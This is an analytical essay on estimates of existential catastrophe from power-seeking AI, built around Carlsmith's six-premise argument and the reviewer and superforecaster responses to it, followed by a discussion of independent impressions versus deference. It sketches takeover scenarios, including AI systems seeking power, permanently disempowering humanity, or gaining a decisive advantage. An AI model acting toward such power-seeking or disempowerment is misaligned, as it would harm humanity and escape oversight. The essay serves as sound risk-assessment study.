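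Expecting to feel more afraid later is not always a good reason to raise an estimate now. Someone with a phobia of flying knows she will think a crash more likely once she is on the plane, but she should not raise her estimate beforehand for that reason. Carlsmith raises this case himself and says that whether to defer to a future reaction is a matter of judgement. He trusts his future self more than his present one because his future self will have seen more. That is a fair reason to defer to reactions he will actually have, but in 2021 he could only predict them, and nobody else can check whether he predicted them correctly. The argument does show that two of his published numbers clashed with his own expectations, but he could also have removed the clash by deciding that he would be less frightened than he had supposed.

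His estimate kept changing afterwards. In the same essay he wrote that on some days he could not see how things would go well, while on others the argument seemed suspiciously specific, a doubt he had already reported in 2021. He discussed a suggestion from the researcher Katja Grace that people can keep only part of the evidence in mind at a time, so their numbers change depending on which part that is.

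### Carlsmith's later figures

Carlsmith seems never to have published revised probabilities for the six premises. *AI Probability Trees*, a post that turns the argument into an interactive diagram, lists the original numbers with a warning that he "no longer fully endorses these", but gives no replacements. *Summary*, a condensed account of his essay "Existential risk from power-seeking AI", reports only that he thinks it more likely than not that people will be able to build the AI systems his argument concerns by 2070, which is compatible with his original 65% and with any other figure above half. Readers can therefore change the inputs behind the 5%, but not those behind the estimate that replaced it.

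Carlsmith's most recent public estimate appears to date from November 2025, when he left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he wrote that the technology companies like Anthropic are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's future. According to *Joe Carlsmith*, a profile on the website of the research organisation Forethought, he works at Anthropic on Claude's constitution, a document about how the model should behave.

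That could mean anything from 10% to 99%, and it has no deadline. The 2022 figure covered only catastrophes before 2070 from AI systems seeking power, so a person could consistently give 8% for that and 15% for the broader claim. The two statements alone do not show whether Carlsmith's estimate changed. He did write in 2025 that working through a plan for making superintelligent AI safe had made him more pessimistic, but he did not say by how much.

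In 2021, Carlsmith worried that having friends selected for their concern about AI might push his estimate up. When he joined Anthropic, he expected some pressure in the other direction, because he thought he was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical person there, and because holding shares in the company could make its failures harder to face. He planned to keep talking to people with a range of opinions. But he would not promise to stop his views from moving closer to his new colleagues', because he did not think he had strong enough reason to distrust in advance the conclusions he might reach there.

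## Reviewers and superforecasters on the same six premises

Carlsmith set out his premises so that readers could replace his probabilities with their own, and two groups of people did. In 2021 Open Philanthropy asked outside researchers to review the draft report, and in 2022 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to a panel of superforecasters. Most participants gave a probability for each premise and also an overall probability of catastrophe. Comparing the overall probability with the product of the premise probabilities shows whether a participant's overall view differed from what their premises implied.

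### The invited reviews

Open Philanthropy sent each reviewer a list of questions with instructions, which Aschenbrenner (2021) reproduces in *Alignment report reviewer questions*. Open Philanthropy told reviewers that short answers were fine and that it planned to share them with Carlsmith so that he could improve the next version. Carlsmith (2021) published most of the reviews that December in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, along with some of his replies. He later added reviews by the forecaster Eli Lifland and the philosopher Ben Levinstein. An academic economist also reviewed the report but kept the review private.

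The table gives the product of each public reviewer's premises and the overall probability that he or she stated for catastrophe by 2070.

| Reviewer | Product of premises | Stated overall |
|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | 77% (three premises) | Above 77% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 44% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 30% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 11% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 9% | 9% |
| Christian Tarsney | 3.5% | 3.5% |
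| Anonymous software engineer | 2.3% | 2% |
| David Wallace | 1.7% (five premises) | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | Incomplete | Below 0.001% |
| David Thorstad | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

The highest estimate is almost four million times the lowest, which came from the philosopher Thorstad. He gave 0.1% to the premise that safe systems will be much harder to build than attractive but dangerous ones, and 0.5% to the premise that humanity would permanently lose power. Those two probabilities alone multiply to one in 200,000.

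Wallace, also a philosopher, and the anonymous engineer both arrived at 2%, but they disagreed sharply on individual premises. Wallace thought it only 10% likely that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, but 95% likely that dangerous ones, once deployed, would cause more than $1 trillion of damage. The engineer put feasibility at 90% and the damage at 10%, expecting people to learn from smaller failures first. If APS systems became feasible tomorrow, Wallace would have to raise his estimate about tenfold, while the engineer's would hardly change.

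Nine of the twelve stated overall figures match the product of the six premises, allowing for rounding. Kokotajlo's is the clearest exception. His premises multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. He expected advanced AI around 2030 and doubted that people would get useful warnings or respond well to them. If he kept his 77% for the first premise and expected almost no risk without it, 65% implies an 84% chance of catastrophe once APS systems are feasible, compared with the 57% implied by his other five premises.

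Kokotajlo objected that the method suffers from the multiple-stage fallacy, and he also argued for giving at least minimal deference to pessimists. Even a little deference could matter. A person at 5% who gives a tenth of the weight to somebody at 90% ends up at 13.5%, whereas giving the same weight to somebody at 0.1% takes her down only to about 4.5%. If Kokotajlo applied this argument to his 65%, that number is partly an all-things-considered credence, but his 44% could also contain some deference.

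Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit co-founded by Yudkowsky. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* he used the three-premise version of the argument and gave 85%, 95% and 95%. He thought the product, 77%, was a bit low, because he had made the estimates quickly without properly allowing for the multiple-stage fallacy, and because some catastrophes would not fit all three premises. When Carlsmith asked for examples, Soares mostly pointed to people deploying misaligned systems by accident. He had also replaced Carlsmith's definition of APS systems with his own idea of AI worth worrying about, so he and Carlsmith were not estimating quite the same thing.

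The way Carlsmith split up the argument cannot explain much of the gap between 5% and 77%, which Soares himself took as a sign of serious disagreement about AI. Timelines explain little of it either, since using Soares's 85% for the timelines premise in Carlsmith's three-premise version raises the result only from 4.55% to about 6%. Soares expected that an AI system could win a decisive advantage over humanity by thinking alone, for example by designing microscopic machines, and that such abilities would arrive in jumps. Carlsmith answered that early planes flew only hundreds of feet and then improved gradually.

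Lifland's overall estimate, 30%, equals the product of his probabilities for the six premises. He said he would put 35–40% on any existential catastrophe involving AI, whether or not it fitted those premises. The higher figure covers a wider event, so it does not mean he distrusted his multiplication, although he did think the report's framing pushed estimates down.

### The multiple-stage fallacy and Carlsmith's reply

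Yudkowsky criticizes both the failure to update later premises on earlier ones and the reluctance to assign very high probabilities. That reluctance alone can greatly lower an estimate. If six premises each deserve 95%, their product is 74%, but a forecaster who won't go above 80% on any of them gets at most 26%. A commenter on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* pointed out that anyone with a little creativity could add dozens of near-certain steps. Ten such steps at 99% each would lower an estimate by about a tenth.

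In comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the 2021 forum post that introduced the report, Rob Bensinger raised the fallacy and a more basic objection. Putting the risk at 5% means being 95% confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed to him "an awful lot of confidence". He thought that if catastrophe was coming, somebody who had studied the question so carefully should not end up about 94% sure that it wasn't. He accepted that long study can justify such confidence when a claim needs many unlikely things to be true.

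Carlsmith replied that a person who estimates the conclusion directly may not notice how many separate things have to happen. He took the fallacy seriously but did not think the answer was to stop splitting claims up. He also doubted that his premises missed much. The last three would be true in almost any catastrophe of this kind, so the premises most likely to be false in one were those about incentives and the difficulty of building safe systems. He did not think catastrophes in which either of those was false made up more than about half of the risk.

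Another commenter drew on forecasting practice to defend the method, arguing that people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events, such as a war following a clash between two armies, and that working through the intermediate steps usually lowers the estimate. But the longest chain this commenter had used had four steps. The commenter also described the opposite mistake, in which someone lists several routes to an event, finds each fairly plausible, and concludes that the event must be very likely.

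Soares thought Carlsmith should have divided survival into steps instead of catastrophe, because he believed survival requires a long series of things to go right. If it takes four successes, each 70% likely given the ones before, the chance of survival is 24% and the chance of catastrophe is 76%. Any bias from multiplication lowers the estimate for whichever outcome is divided into steps, so it would make Carlsmith's estimate of catastrophe too low and Soares's too high.

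Lifland made the related complaint that Carlsmith's premises encourage readers to picture one dangerous system and ask whether it would succeed, which makes it easy to forget how many companies and governments might deploy one. If 20 organisations each had an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one did would be 64%. He thought people should estimate the chance of reaching a "win condition", which good board game players often think about and which means a position from which they are confident of winning. For AI, this would be a stable situation in which nobody will deploy systems that disempower humanity.

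Carlsmith agreed that the report could say more about the need for such a situation. But he thought estimating the chance of a near-ideal future was too broad, because it would include deliberate misuse of AI and risks unrelated to AI. Lifland answered that a situation can be stable enough to prevent catastrophe without being close to ideal.

### The Good Judgment panel

Open Philanthropy paid Good Judgment $231,000 to have superforecasters review the report and make their own predictions. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten classed as AI experts and eleven as non-experts, estimated the premises working alone. They then discussed the questions on a shared platform where they could challenge one another, and other superforecasters added their own estimates. Good Judgment reopened the questions in May 2023 for a last round and took the median of everyone's latest forecast. Carlsmith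 published the results that October.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Panel median, September 2022 | Panel median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible by 2070 | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Safe ones much harder to build | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. More than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
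| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the column | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Stated overall | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The May panel of superforecasters gave the first three premises a combined probability of 42%, compared with Carlsmith's 21%. After the fourth premise, their estimates were close, with the panel giving a 10% chance of more than $1 trillion of damage and Carlsmith 13.5%. They disagreed most about the fifth premise. Carlsmith thought such damage had a 40% chance of growing until humanity lost power for good, and the panel thought 5%. The panel also gave only 40% to the sixth premise, that this would be an existential catastrophe, while Carlsmith gave it 95%. With his 95%, the panel's product for all six premises would be about 0.5%.

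Between the two rounds, the product of the medians fell from 0.9% to 0.2%, while the stated overall probability rose from 0.3% to 1%. New people had joined, so discussion alone may not explain either change.

### Direct and multiplied estimates

Good Judgment asked its forecasters a question that the invited reviewers had not answered. After describing the multiple-stage fallacy, it asked whether the product of their probabilities for the six premises differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly to a catastrophe in which all six were true, and if so in which direction.

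In the September 2022 figures, 13 of the 21 forecasters gave an overall probability equal, after rounding, to the product of their premise probabilities. They may have checked the product against a direct estimate and found no difference, or they may only have multiplied. Three others gave incomplete numbers or numbers that do not allow a fair comparison. The remaining five gave an overall probability that clearly differs from their product.

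Four of the five forecasters gave answers suggesting that multiplying their premises produced too low a figure, though one of these answers is ambiguous. An AI expert whose premises multiply to 0.007% put the overall risk at 5%, and another whose premises multiply to 0.4% put it at 15%. A non-expert whose premises multiply to 2.8% put it at 5%. The ambiguous answer, "20% or around 0%", came from a second non-expert, whose premises multiply to almost nothing. The fifth forecaster's overall estimate was 12%, lower than the 16% from multiplying.

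The two AI experts may have made the mistake that the question described. One gave 7%, 5% and 6% for the last three premises and 5% overall. Someone who assumed the earlier premises were true would rarely give numbers so close to their overall estimate, but someone estimating each event from scratch might. If that is what happened, the 5% reflects the expert's opinion better than the product does. Two cases out of 21 are weak evidence about forecasters in general, but they show how far a product can be from the opinion of the person who supplied its inputs.

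### How the panel reached 1%

The panel's 1% and the 0.2% implied by its median probabilities for the premises are estimates for the same event, an existential catastrophe by 2070 in which all six premises are true. The 1% is the median of the overall probabilities that the forecasters gave, not a product of other probabilities.

A median of products can exceed a product of medians. Suppose three forecasters each assign probabilities to two premises. One gives 0.9 and 0.3, another gives 0.3 and 0.9, and the last gives 0.3 and 0.3. The median for each premise is 0.3, so the medians multiply to 0.09. But the forecasters' own products are 0.27, 0.27 and 0.09, and the median of these is 0.27. The gap arises because the first two forecasters each gave a high probability to one premise and a low probability to the other. It can occur even if no forecaster makes a mistake and each one's direct estimate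 equals their own product.

The product of the medians can also exceed the median product. If the last forecaster gives 0.9 and 0.9, the medians multiply to 0.81, but the median product is still 0.27. Something similar happened in September 2022, when the median probabilities for the premises multiplied to 0.9% but the median of the individual products was about 0.14%. The median stated figure was higher than the median product, at 0.3%, partly because some forecasters stated figures above their own products.

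By May 2023 the stated median was five times the product of the medians, 0.2%. The disagreement among forecasters may have changed enough to produce this gap, or more of them may have decided that their products were too low. The published individual forecasts cover only the first round, so readers cannot tell how much each explanation contributed. Either way, the 0.2% is not the panel's opinion and may not be any member's.

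Good Judgment also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. The panel gave a 12% chance that AGI would exist by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. If AGI exists by 2070, the panel gave a 6% chance that people losing control of it would cause human extinction or drastically curtail humanity's future by 2200.

Unlike the 1%, the 6% is conditional on AGI arriving, covers an extra 130 years and does not require the six premises to hold. Multiplying it by the 40% chance of AGI gives about 2.4% for AGI by 2070 followed by catastrophe by 2200. This figure is rough because it is another product of medians, but it is consistent with a 1% risk by 2070.

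The panel gave 80% to APS systems being feasible by 2070 but only 40% to AGI existing by then, which is harder to explain. Carlsmith noted that the two definitions differ, so both answers can be right. An APS system only has to beat the best humans at some tasks that confer power, and his premise requires only that people could afford to build one. He was unsure whether these differences justified so large a gap.

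### Carlsmith's response

Carlsmith moved slightly toward the superforecasters' estimate but did not publish a new number. He compared their 1% with the 5% in his report, although by then he had raised his own estimate to more than 10%. His actual estimate therefore differed from theirs by at least a factor of ten.

He gave three reasons for not moving further. He did not find the forecasters' written arguments very persuasive. He did not know how far to trust superforecasters' numbers alone on questions decades ahead, where they have less of a track record. And he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people considered the risk lower than he did, so learning of another such group gave him less reason to change his estimate than it otherwise would have. He was especially unwilling to defer on the last premise, since whether losing power counts as an existential catastrophe is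 largely a philosophical question.

Still, he thought he had to lower his estimate somewhat. Higher numbers from the panel would have made him more confident, so by the rule about averages that he used in his 2023 essay, lower numbers had to make him less confident. The size of the change depends on what he expected. Suppose he was at 12%, thought the panel was 80% likely to give a lower number, and would have gone up to 16% if it gave a higher one. Then a lower number should move him to 11%, because 0.8 × 11% + 0.2 × 16% = 12%. He had not written down a forecast, but thought he would have expected the panel to be lower.

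Carlsmith also raised a problem with his first reason. He and the superforecasters mostly knew about the same considerations but disagreed about how to weigh them. Skill at weighing considerations may be what makes superforecasters accurate, and that skill may not show in their written arguments. Someone who changes his view only when a written argument persuades him could therefore miss most of what they have to offer. Carlsmith left open how much weight to give their conclusions.

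### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) describes a larger exercise over the same months, a tournament that ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, most of them specialists in particular risks. Participants worked alone and then in teams, and could win money for persuasive arguments and for predicting what other participants would say. The tournament could not pay them for the accuracy of their forecasts about 2100.

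The tournament asked directly about catastrophe and extinction instead of using Carlsmith's premises. It defined catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The median forecast for AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 was 12% among AI experts and 2.13% among superforecasters. For AI-caused extinction, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. Carlsmith's estimate also covers worlds in which billions of people survive but permanently lose control to AI, which neither tournament question counts.

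The two groups' views hardly converged over months of contact. Several participants disputed the obvious interpretation, that each side heard the other's case and rejected it. One, answering Carlsmith's remarks about the tournament, wrote that "barely any arguing happened", at least in their subgroup. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, said that the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions and that he had no way to get sceptics to look closely at recent progress. Another participant thought the best discussions came in the later stages, so the quality of discussion probably varied between teams.

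The forecasts also may not have been independent. The background material included earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%. One participant recalled that perhaps an eighth of their group had copied the structure of Carlsmith's forecast and put in their own numbers. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to one in 15 million when the researchers changed how they asked the question. Experts are presumably less sensitive to how a question is asked, but the second digit of 0.38% still shouldn't be given much weight.

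The institute tested the complaint about effort in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of that fall owed little to the sceptics, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention that AI risk had received after the release of GPT-4. Lack of effort is therefore a poor explanation for the disagreement, although an experiment with 22 hand-picked people cannot settle the question.

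The groups also differed over the kind of reasoning that Carlsmith's report relies on. Worried participants were more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments, while sceptics doubted that such arguments help predict the future and wanted demonstrations of dangerous behaviour instead. That doubt concerns the method, so changing one or two of Carlsmith's probabilities would not answer it. Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for future events that would shift participants' views, and one of the most informative for both groups was whether their own peers had changed their minds.

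## Why forecasters separate independent impressions from deferred beliefs

The main practical reason to keep an independent impression separate from the belief a person holds after deferring is that it helps others understand why estimates have changed. A forecaster may hear that people she respects have raised their estimates of AI risk. If they found new evidence, she has a reason to raise hers too. If they were following one another, or somebody whose opinion she has already counted, she has much less reason to. She can't tell which happened from their final credences alone. The distinction got its name in an argument about whether people defer enough.

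### How the distinction got its name

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to judge the lengths of lines after a group of his assistants had all given the same wrong answer. A later analysis found that a quarter of the subjects never went along with the group in 12 trials, and that only 32% of all the answers were wrong. Textbooks usually present the results as a warning about conformity, but Hal Finney (2008), in *Conformity Questions*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, was dismayed that people had conformed so little. He argued that when eight people contradict what one person sees, the eight are nearly always right.

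A reader named Rolf Nelson commented that there was no accepted term for the opinion a person held before taking others' opinions into account. Finney replied in a second post, *Naming Beliefs*, arguing that people who follow the majority need such a term as much as anyone. When people guess how many beans are in a jar, their average is more accurate if they write their guesses down than if they call them out in turn, because people who call out adjust to the guesses they have already heard. According to the EA Forum's history of the term, Yudkowsky then suggested "independent impression". Others, including the economist Robin Hanson, suggested "independent belief" and "first impression", and no term became standard at the time.

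Later writers drew the line in slightly different places. In 2009 Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk proposed separating "individual impressions", based only on evidence a person has verified for herself, from beliefs that also use other people's impressions. Under that rule, a fact she took on trust from a textbook could not support an individual impression. Katja Grace was more permissive in *Impression track records* (2017). She let other people's views count toward a person's "impression" if they changed what seemed true to that person, and used "belief" for what the person would bet on. For example, Grace might think a friend's project will fail, notice that several friends who do similar work are excited about it, and conclude that it will probably succeed even though it still looks unpromising to her.

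Lewis's "credence by my lights" dates from the same year and comes from a long defence of deferring to experts. Michael Aird's 2021 post "Independent impressions" turned the idea into habits. He tries to track his own impression separately from his all-things-considered belief, to feel comfortable stating the impression even when people with more expertise disagree, and to make clear which of the two he is stating. Lewis thought the impression was usually more useful to publish, because other people can combine it with their own, and that the all-things-considered credence was mostly for private use.

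Grace also argues that recording impressions helps show whom to trust. Someone who always adopts the average of ten good judges will have an excellent record but add no judgement of their own. Forming a sound first opinion and combining other people's opinions well may be different skills, and a record of final beliefs doesn't separate them. She doubts that many people would record their impressions, since they rarely keep records of any kind.

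### What may enter an independent impression

An independent impression may reflect other people's reasons but not the mere fact of their belief. This rule is easy to apply when a colleague shows Ruth a safeguard she had overlooked, but harder when disagreement leads someone to recheck her own work.

Zach Barnett's *Six Roles for Inclination*, a philosophy paper on what people think once they set others' opinions aside, describes a character named Ash who solves a logic problem, then learns that her stronger teammate Violet got a different answer. Ash checks her working, finds a mistake and arrives at Violet's answer herself. Her own assessment has changed. Violet's disagreement prompted the check, but the logic problem alone justifies Ash's new answer.

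In another case the team has to say whether a statement is a tautology. Ash correctly works out that the statement is true in every possible case, and she remembers that this is what "tautology" means. Then she sees that Violet has answered no. She decides that she must have misremembered, that the word probably means a contradiction, and that the answer is therefore no. She can now derive this answer step by step, but Barnett argues that her own assessment is still that the statement is a tautology. Her only evidence for the new definition is Violet's answer, so setting aside Violet's opinion means setting aside the new definition too.

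Deference can also enter an estimate through one of its premises. Suppose Ruth gives her third premise 30%, sees that her peers give it far less, decides she must be overestimating it, and lowers it to 10%. The product of her premises falls from 6% to 2%. The new figure looks like the output of her own argument, but it fell because she deferred to her peers.

Some testimony is hard to classify. Hanson pointed out in 2009 that there is "a whole range of indirection" between what a person has checked and what she has merely heard. It is unclear, for example, whether a fact she recently looked up in an encyclopedia counts as her own impression. Barnett raises a similar problem for his own account. A historian studying what a dead philosopher believed should obviously consider what the philosopher's contemporaries thought he believed, even though their opinions are testimony on the question she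 is asking.

If forecasters excluded all testimony from their independent impressions, they would have almost no evidence, since few of them have run the experiments they cite. A workable compromise is to exclude other people's estimates of the risk but accept their claims about the facts used to estimate it. Even then, if two forecasters take the date of advanced AI from the same survey of researchers, an error in the survey will affect both of their impressions of the risk.

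### How deferred reports distort a group's estimate

Suppose three people's own estimates of some risk are 40%, 10% and 10%, which average 20%. They then speak in turn, each reporting the average of his own estimate and every number he has heard.

| Speaker | Own estimate | Numbers heard | Report | Weight of own estimate in the group's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | None | 40% | 6/9 |
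| Second | 10% | 40% | 25% | 2/9 |
| Third | 10% | 40%, 25% | 25% | 1/9 |

The reports average 30%, but the true average is 20%. The first speaker's estimate makes up all of his own report and half of each of the other two. It makes up half of the third report because the third speaker hears it once directly and again as part of the second speaker's 25%. The third speaker's estimate makes up only a third of his own report and none of the others, so the first speaker's estimate has six times as much weight in the average.

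The result depends on who speaks first. If the two people at 10% speak before the one at 40%, the reports are 10%, 10% and 20%, and the average is 13.3%. Under this rule, the first speaker's estimate makes up half of every later report, however many people follow. In a group of ten, it accounts for 55% of the group's average, while the tenth speaker's estimate accounts for 1%.

A careful third speaker who knows that the second speaker averaged could do better. He can work out that 25% is halfway between 40% and 10%, and report 20%. But an outsider who averages the three reports, 40%, 25% and 20%, will still get 28.3%, and only somebody who knows how the speakers deferred can tell that 20% is the right answer. In real discussions, people defer by different amounts, at different times, to people who may have deferred already. Lewis said that detecting double counting from final credences was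 nearly intractable, and suggested that people report their independent impressions as well.

The distortion is worse when some people defer and others don't. Barnett describes a patient who sees two equally good doctors. They reach opposite diagnoses and then compare notes. One always sticks to her first opinion, and the other suspends judgement whenever a colleague disagrees. The patient hears that one doctor is confident and the other is undecided, and wrongly concludes that the confident one is probably right. The undecided doctor's neutrality already reflects the confident doctor's view. If both had reported their first diagnosis, the patient would have seen that the evidence is evenly balanced.

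Modest people's opinions therefore tend to drop out of a published average. Granovskiy et al. (2015) found that some people were more easily influenced than others when they revised their guesses after seeing their peers' guesses, but that lack of competence was not significantly associated with willingness to change. If the people who changed their minds most readily were also the worst judges, losing their opinions would matter less. The data fitted a model in which a person first decides whether to use her peers' guesses and, if she does, moves toward their average in proportion to her distance from it.

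Economists study an extreme version of the problem, called an information cascade. Suppose people choose in turn between two options, A and B. Each has a private clue that points to the better option two-thirds of the time, and each can see the earlier choices but not the clues behind them. If the first two people choose A, the third should choose A even if their own clue points to B, because two clues outweigh one. The fourth person therefore learns nothing from the third choice and is in the same position as the third. A hundred people may all choose A based on two clues, and when the first two people agree, they are both wrong one time in five. If all hundred had voted on their own clues, the majority would be wrong less than one time in a thousand.

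Nobody makes a mistake in this example, but people also read too much into each other's behaviour. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke seep into a room where people were filling in a questionnaire. Of those sitting alone, 75% reported it. When three people sat together, somebody reported it in only 38% of the groups, because each took the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong.

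Forecasters who state probabilities reveal more than people who only choose A or B, so a forecasting panel should lose less information than a cascade does. The panel still has to collect members' probabilities before they talk, as Good Judgment did in 2022.

### How much weight to give a peer

Forecasters who know each other's independent impressions still have to decide how far to move toward them. Lewis takes an extreme position, arguing that in nearly all cases a person should give their own conviction no more weight than that of one other equally reliable person.

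Lewis imagines Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees and have told each other everything they noticed about one of them. Adam is 80% confident that it is an oak and Beatrice is 40% confident. An outsider who knows only this should say 60%, since he has no reason to favour either of them. Lewis argues that Adam has no better reason to favour himself, because somebody has misjudged the evidence and it is as likely to be Adam as Beatrice. Adam's 80% already took the shape of the leaves into account, so he would be counting it twice if he went back up toward 80% because the shape still felt like a strong reason.

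Lewis also makes the familiar point that the average of many people's estimates tends to be more accurate than one person's. If ten people's errors are independent, the typical error of their average is about a third of one person's error. With a hundred people it is a tenth. Averaging helps much less when the errors are correlated. If the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.5, the typical error of the average is √(0.5 + 0.5/n) times one person's error, where n is the number of people. Ten people then cut the error by only about 26%, and no number of people can cut it by more than about 29%. A large group whose members have read the same essays therefore deserves much less deference than an equally large group whose members formed their views independently.

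Averaging also fails when people have separate evidence. Lewis takes an example from Finney in which two coins land heads and each of two people sees only one of them. Both say there is a 50% chance that both coins are heads, so the average is 50%. But either would have said 0% after seeing tails, so each can infer from the other's 50% that the other saw heads, and both should be certain that both coins are heads. Averaging suits peers who have shared their evidence and still weigh it differently, which is how Carlsmith described his disagreement with the superforecasters.

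Philosophers who defend holding firm point to cases where one person is right. Suppose Adam judged the leaves correctly and Beatrice made a mistake. The evidence then supported 80% all along, and it seems odd that her mistake should make 60% the reasonable answer for him. Defenders of equal weight reply that Beatrice would say the same about Adam, and neither can tell from their own reasoning who is right. This reply is hard to answer if the two are equally reliable and both know it, but outside thought experiments people seldom know that.

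In 2007 the philosopher Adam Elga raised another worry about giving peers' opinions equal weight. If a person counts 99 others as her peers, her own careful study of the question gets only 1% of the weight, and she might as well form her views by taking a poll. Lewis more or less accepts that conclusion. He thinks it looks strange only because people overrate their own judgement, and he compares averaging your opinion with an expert's to owning an atomic clock and repeatedly adjusting it to match a sundial.

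The equal weight rule also seems to defeat itself. Most philosophers who have studied disagreement reject strong versions of it, as Lewis concedes, so a person who defers to experts should defer to them about this and stop deferring. Lewis proposes being modest about everything except the rule for being modest. He admits this is inelegant but says other theories run into similar trouble when applied to themselves. The objection shows that someone who follows the rule may be unable to believe it with confidence, but not that the rule gives less accurate answers.

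The bigger practical difficulty is choosing the peers. Lewis considers somebody in the early 1940s who wonders whether a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones is possible. Experts on explosives would have said no, and physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. To know which group to follow, this person would have to understand that the question was mostly about physics, which would already require knowing a good deal about the subject. AI risk presents the same choice, since machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and full-time AI safety researchers could all plausibly count as the relevant experts and give very different numbers. Ruth's final 6% came from using a group of peers at 3%, and it could have been 20% with another group.

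### Inclination

People who defer often find that the claim they gave up still seems right to them. Barnett calls this an inclination, meaning a judgement based on a person's own assessment of the evidence, setting aside other people's opinions. She can still have the inclination after concluding that the experts who reject the claim are probably correct. It is close to what forecasters call an independent impression, though Barnett argues for it from different examples and defines it more carefully.

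An inclination can differ from a belief about what the evidence supports. When Ash learns that Violet, the better logician, got a different answer to a logic problem, she thinks the problem probably supports Violet's answer, since it supports whatever is correct. Yet when Ash works through it, she still gets her own. An inclination can also differ from what she would have believed if she had never heard from anyone, since she might be so anxious when working alone that she would have had no answer at all. Barnett compares Ash to a juror whom a judge has told to ignore a video the police obtained illegally. The juror still knows about the video, but has to judge what the remaining evidence shows.

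His own example is Newcomb's Problem, a puzzle in decision theory that divides philosophers into "one-boxers" and "two-boxers". The case for one-boxing seems stronger to him whenever he thinks it through. But many of the philosophers he most respects are two-boxers, and if he had to bet, he would probably bet that they are right. He still calls himself a one-boxer and defends the position, because he thinks philosophers should generally defend their inclinations and persuade by the merits of their arguments. A paper on free will, for example, should argue for its theory rather than cite a survey of philosophers.

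This also lets him answer the claim that equal weight defeats itself. Pointing out that most experts reject a view is an argument from popularity. It may be a good reason to be less confident in the view, but it doesn't address the view's merits, so somebody inclined toward equal weight can go on defending it.

Inclinations also explain how two people can disagree while holding the same credence. Suppose Ash and her friend Jet, who is equally good at such problems, reach opposite answers to a problem and both settle on 50%. If either then learned that the other had guessed at random, they would go back to their own original answer. Likewise, two forecasters may both say 6% when one started at 9% and the other at 3%. Publishing only the 6% hides how each would revise it if the people they had deferred to turned out to be unreliable.

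Groups can benefit when members act on their own inclinations. Barnett imagines a team of five that answers logic problems by majority vote. Violet is right 90% of the time and the others 75%, and their errors are independent. The team is right 90% of the time if everyone copies Violet and about 93% if everyone votes for their own answer. Barnett argues that Ash, a teammate, should vote for her own answer even after seeing Violet's, because her vote matters only when the other four split two against two, and three independent answers may well beat two that include Violet's. With his numbers, the two sides are equally likely to be right, so Ash can copy Violet without harming the team. If a second player also copies Violet, she controls three votes and the team is right only 90% of the time. If Violet were right 85% of the time, Ash's own answer would be the better choice when it differed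 from Violet's and her vote mattered, with a 61% chance of being correct.

### Which belief to act on

Voting is unusual because the group combines its members' answers afterwards. A person choosing a career or a research topic has to take other people's views into account herself, so Aird bases such choices on his all-things-considered belief. His own impression is that a permanent dystopia may be more likely than human extinction and deserves more attention than it gets. Few people who have thought hard about existential risk seem to agree, so he has moved partway toward their view and lets that adjusted belief guide his work.

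A commenter on his post argued for acting on the independent impression. If everybody works on what seems most important to them, their efforts will spread across problems in roughly the proportions the community as a whole would favour. If everybody first adjusts toward the same consensus, they may all crowd onto the most popular problem. People also understand their own reasons better than other people's. Someone who acts on another person's conclusion may be less motivated, and may later find that she misunderstood it and that it never supported what she did.

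Aird agreed about understanding and motivation but disputed the argument about spreading effort because people have different strengths. If Alice thinks X matters most but is much better suited to Y, and Bob is the reverse, both may get more of what they want if each works on the other's favourite problem. Aird also thought it would be wasteful for everyone to form a well-informed opinion on every large question, and said that people who share a consensus can still divide the work among several problems. The commenter replied that this requires someone to know how the work is already divided. A shortage of people in an area often leads to jobs or funding there, and the commenter's rule of thumb was to defer when such incentives exist.

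The choice between the two numbers matters only if they would lead to different actions. Ruth would probably do the same things at 9% as at 6%. Someone whose own impression is 0.1% and whose peers average 10% could reasonably choose a different career depending on which number she used.

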